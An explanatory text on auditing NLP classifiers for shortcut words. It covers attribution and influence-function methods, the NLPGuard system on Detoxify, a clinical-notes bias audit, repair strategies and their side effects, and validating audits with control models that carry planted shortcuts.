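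*NormLime* (2019) averages a word's weights only over the explanations that use it, which helps rare words. Wang, Yang and colleagues penalize rare words instead in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021). They subtract λ / log(1 + c) from the score of a word that occurs c times. They describe the result as not very sensitive to λ, but raising λ from 4 to 10 replaced 22 of their top 50 words.

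Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde kept words that occurred at least ten times and appeared in at least five transcripts on average. Because they trained each model five times and counted every occurrence once per run, "something" qualified with only five real occurrences. One of their highest-ranking words was "cookies", which many speakers used because the picture shows a cookie theft. Its mean signed attribution towards dementia was 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.19 between training runs, and its mean absolute attribution was 0.30. SHAP, which they applied to one of the five runs, gave the word a slightly negative mean, so a team that reported "cookies" as evidence for dementia would be relying on a sign that changes with the method. Of 20 top words, only 11 had the same direction under integrated gradients and SHAP.

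In a large vocabulary, some words will score high by chance. Suppose 5,000 words have no effect, each occurs in four texts, and their scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each word's mean then has a standard error of 0.1, and the highest of the 5,000 means will typically be about 0.37, above "keith" in the table. The team therefore needs a correction like the one in UNMASK that counts every word considered, including those that never reached the shortlist. The team can also choose the words on half of the texts and compute their scores again on the other half. Both calculations should treat the text as the unit, because thirty occurrences in one post are not thirty independent observations.

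### Tracing a word to its cause

The first check should be to count how often each shortlisted word appears in each category of the training texts, since this takes little effort. A second dataset for the same task can then help separate shortcuts from words that are relevant to the category. Wang, Yang and colleagues apply one sentiment classifier to two kinds of review, score the words in each by their attention weights, rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtract one set from the other. "Terrible" should matter in both kinds of review, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews.

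"Ambitious" may also matter only in film reviews, although it is real praise there. A further step therefore replaces each remaining word with close synonyms and drops the word from the list if the classifier's accuracy hardly changes. In one review of a kitchen product, replacing "bread" with "loaf" switched the prediction from negative to positive. Three annotators judged whether each listed word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table shows the share of the top 50 words that they considered shortcuts:

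| Reviews | Important words | After comparing datasets | After the synonym test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The annotators judged only relevance to sentiment, so these figures do not show that the classifier relied on words such as "burgers" or "Pyrex". The comparison also misses shortcuts that both datasets share. If film and blender reviewers both write "3 out of 10", the number matters in both datasets and looks like a genuine sentiment word.

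Influence functions trace a single prediction back to the training texts that contributed most to it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from robust statistics. The influence of training text i on the prediction for text x is

influence = ∇L(x) · H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from a given label. For x, that label is the model's own prediction. The gradients ∇L measure how the loss changes with the model's parameters, and H describes the curvature of the average training loss. A positive value means that removing text i from the training data should make the model less confident in its prediction for x.

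The theory holds only for models simpler than BERT, so *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) checked it by retraining. Removing the 10% of training texts with the highest influence lowered confidence by an average of 6.0 percentage points on film reviews and 11.6 on natural language inference. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7 points on film reviews and raised it by 0.1 on inference. For a HANS pair whose two sentences share most of their words, the most influential training pairs also had high word overlap, although their topics were unrelated.

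Han and colleagues warn that a pattern in the influential texts is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the model relied on it. The method is also slow, so it is best kept for a few puzzling errors. Explaining one prediction took about ten minutes with 10,000 training texts, so explaining 1,000 would take about a week on the same hardware.

Influential texts can be long, and a reader may not see what they have in common. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) therefore highlights the words that account for their influence. In a test on 100 film reviews containing a numerical rating, integrated gradients alone ranked a number among the top five words for 78% of the reviews, and six versions of the combined method did so for between 48% and 99%. Removing the rating changed only 9% of the predictions, so a number can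 rank in the top five without deciding the prediction.

They also explained the mistakes of a classifier for hateful and offensive tweets, then masked the suspicious words to confirm their influence. Masking a random token changed 1.8% of predictions, while masking "you" changed 13.6% and masking "the" changed 12.7%. This is strong evidence that the classifier reacts to generic words. Replacing "you" and "the" with similar function words would show how much of the effect comes from disrupting the grammar.

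### NLPGuard and the Detoxify model

Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) combined several of these steps into an automatic system called *NLPGuard*. It looks for words that refer to any of the nine characteristics the UK Equality Act 2010 protects, such as race, religion, disability and sexual orientation. They tested it on Detoxify, a public BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. Detoxify labelled 36,148 of 153,164 test comments as toxic.

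The first component, the explainer, computes attributions for the comments labelled toxic, adds up each word's scores and divides the total by the word's frequency. Greco and colleagues compared integrated gradients with SHAP. The two methods' lists of 400 top words had 307 in common. Integrated gradients took about 0.2 seconds per comment, or two hours for all the toxic predictions, while SHAP took 30 seconds per comment, or twelve and a half days. Removing the top words from the test comments lowered the F1 score, at first more steeply with integrated gradients, so they chose integrated gradients.

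The second component, the identifier, decides which of the 400 words refer to a protected characteristic. The count depends heavily on who decides:

| Judge | Protected words among the 400 |
|---|---|
| First expert | 72 |
| Second expert | 66 |
| Crowd workers | 108 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93 |
| Existing list of 51 words | 9 |

Greco and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.81 between the two experts, 0.67 and 0.56 between GPT-3.5 and each expert, and 0.48 and 0.44 between the crowd workers and each expert. GPT-3.5 was a better substitute for an expert than the crowd workers were, but it labelled at least 21 more words as protected than either expert did. The headline finding that 23% of the most predictive words are protected uses GPT-3.5's labels, and with the experts' labels it would be 17% or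 18%.

The third component, the moderator, changes the training data so that developers can train a new classifier. The table compares five ways of changing the data. "New words" are protected words that were not on the original classifier's list.

| Change to the training comments | F1 | Protected words in the top 400 | New words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.815 | 93 | – |
| Delete comments that contain a protected word | 0.816 | 37 | 21 |
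| Delete only the words | 0.828 | 40 | 19 |
| Replace each word with a similar one | 0.812 | 56 | 20 |
| Add copies with five similar words | 0.783 | 80 | 30 |
| Replace each word with a more general one | 0.812 | 51 | 19 |

Deletion worked best, probably because a replacement can itself be a protected word. Even so, about half of the protected words on the lists after deletion had not been there before. The problem was worse in a classifier that sorted political posts by sentiment. Among its 200 most negative words, 16 were protected. Deleting them from the negative training posts removed 14 of them from the list, but 14 other protected words replaced them.

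NLPGuard leaves out some steps of a full audit. It explains only toxic predictions, so it is poorly suited to finding words that wrongly make a comment look harmless. Greco and colleagues also measured success by counting protected words in the new top 400, not by editing those words in comments. The identifier classifies words without context, so it treats "black" the same in a comment about people as in one about a desk. To find generic words such as "posting" and "the", which refer to no protected characteristic, an auditor would have to change the identifier's criterion. The identifier could instead check whether a word gives any reason to prefer one category over another.

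### An audit of clinical notes

In *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) audited classifiers that predict a later anxiety diagnosis from a child's medical notes. They trained one model for each of five ages, from 5 to 15. Average accuracy was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models missed cases more often among girls than boys, with a false negative rate 9 percentage points higher.

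Ive and colleagues looked for the words that mattered by pooling the five with the highest LIME weights from each of 100 predictions, the ten most confident of each kind at each age. Names and gendered pronouns made up 10% of the distinct words in the anxiety list and 4% in the no-anxiety list. Each gendered word in the anxiety list appeared only once on average, which is weak evidence of a consistent effect. Confident predictions were also a poor choice for studying this failure, because the models were more often uncertain about girls, and some of the missed cases were probably among those uncertain predictions.

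Ive and colleagues had matched patients with and without anxiety by age and sex, so a patient's sex alone could not predict the label. But boys' notes were about 540 words longer on average than girls' and came more often from specialist departments such as neurology. The researchers therefore tried two repairs on the training notes. One replaced names and gendered pronouns with neutral terms, and the other removed the 20% of sentences with the least distinctive words.

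Neutral terms alone slightly widened the gap in false negative rates. Removing sentences narrowed it by 27% on average, while removing random sentences had no consistent effect. So the words that LIME had identified were not the main cause of the gap.

The average also doesn't show how the gap narrowed. At age 5, the gap fell from 13 points to 2, mostly because the rate for boys rose from 24% to 34%, while the rate for girls fell from 37% to 36%. At age 10, the gap grew from 8 points to 14. At age 15, both groups gained, but false alarms increased. A hospital would need to see the rates for each group and age before deciding whether this was an improvement.

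### Repairs and their side effects

Deleting or masking a word is the simplest repair, but it can narrow the accuracy gap between groups by lowering accuracy for one of them. Wang, Yang and colleagues masked gendered words in the training texts of a classifier that distinguished surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The accuracy gap between men and women shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9, but accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%, and accuracy for men also fell slightly. When they masked the words in the test texts too, overall accuracy recovered to 97.3%, but the gap widened again to 4.6 points.

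Rebalancing keeps the word in the data but removes its link to the category. In 1,000 training posts with the proportions of the newsgroup data, "Posting" would appear in about 218 posts on atheism and 2 on Christianity. Deleting posts until the counts match would remove 216 posts and leave only four with the word. Collecting 216 more posts on Christianity with the header avoids that loss, but they may be hard to find. Copying header lines into existing posts on Christianity is easier and weakens the link for every word in those lines. Either addition could introduce a new pattern, so the new texts need to be checked.

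Other repairs change the training procedure. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) compares each token's nearest neighbours inside a language model before and after training on a task. It finds that training can move a spurious token's representation towards those of words that really express the category. To counter this, it limits how far the model's parameters or outputs may change, so developers don't have to delete anything. Developers can also penalise attributions directly, as in the toxicity studies, or erase a property such as gender from the model's internal representation. But when Greco and colleagues tried one erasure method on a classifier that recognises nurses' biographies, F1 fell from 0.939 to 0.762, whereas deleting gendered words lowered it only to 0.932.

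### Why a lower attribution does not prove that a repair worked

Suppose a developer deletes "posting" from the newsgroup training texts and trains the classifier again. These are invented scores for one test post that still has its full header:

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "posting" | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Score of "host" | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Fall in probability when the whole header line is deleted | 0.45 | 0.43 |

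"Posting" no longer receives any attribution, but the classifier depends on the header almost as much as before. NLPGuard's new protected words may be substitutes of this kind. If the effect spreads over many words instead of moving to one, each word's score could be too small to put it on the shortlist.

Scores can also shrink because the new classifier is more confident. Suppose a word contributes 2 to the raw score both before and after the repair. If the original classifier gives a text a probability of 0.90, deleting the word lowers it to 0.55, a fall of 0.35. If the repaired classifier gives the same text 0.999, deleting the word lowers it only to 0.993. The word's score drops from 0.35 to 0.006, although its contribution to the raw score is unchanged. Ranks can also mislead, because a word can leave the top 400 when other words rise.

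In the ninth step, the team therefore tests the repaired classifier with the same edits as in the seventh step, including edits that remove related words together. The team also tests it on texts that were not used to find the words or choose the repair, preferably from a source where the shortcut does not hold, like the web pages on religion. If the team tries ten repairs and keeps the one that does best on those texts, it needs a new set of texts for the final figures.

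### Testing the audit itself

If an audit finds no shortcut, the classifier may not have one, or the audit may be too weak to detect it. To find out which, the team can run the whole procedure on control models, which are copies of the classifier with and without a planted shortcut, like those in the blind test for human auditors. The shortcut word should appear as often in the clean copies' training texts as in the other copies', but equally often in every category.

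Suppose there are 20 biased copies and 20 clean ones. The audit confirms the planted word in 14 of the biased copies and 1 of the clean ones, so it misses 30% of the shortcuts and has a false alarm rate of 5%. The team should also report the step at which the audit missed each of the other six words. If four of them never reached the minimum count, a larger sample of texts would help more than a better explanation method. With few controls, these rates are very uncertain. Even if an audit finds the shortcut in all of ten biased copies, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

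Published tests cover parts of this process. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested their procedure on biographies from which earlier researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians to encourage a gender shortcut. The procedure ranked 6 of 12 gendered words in its top 10 and 9 in its top 50. There was no version without the shortcut for comparison, so the test provides little information about false alarms. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted adjectives, first names or pronouns in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them. The students identified 32% with integrated gradients and 47% with highlighted training texts, but they knew that something had been planted.

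Results from control models apply only to shortcuts like the planted ones, so some of these models should have a rare word with a weak link to the category. Each copy needs its own training run, which takes little compute for a model the size of BERT. For a large language model that classifies by prompt, the team can instead plant the rule in the prompt, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with their secret biases. However, a rule that a model is told to follow may be easier to detect than one it has learned from data.
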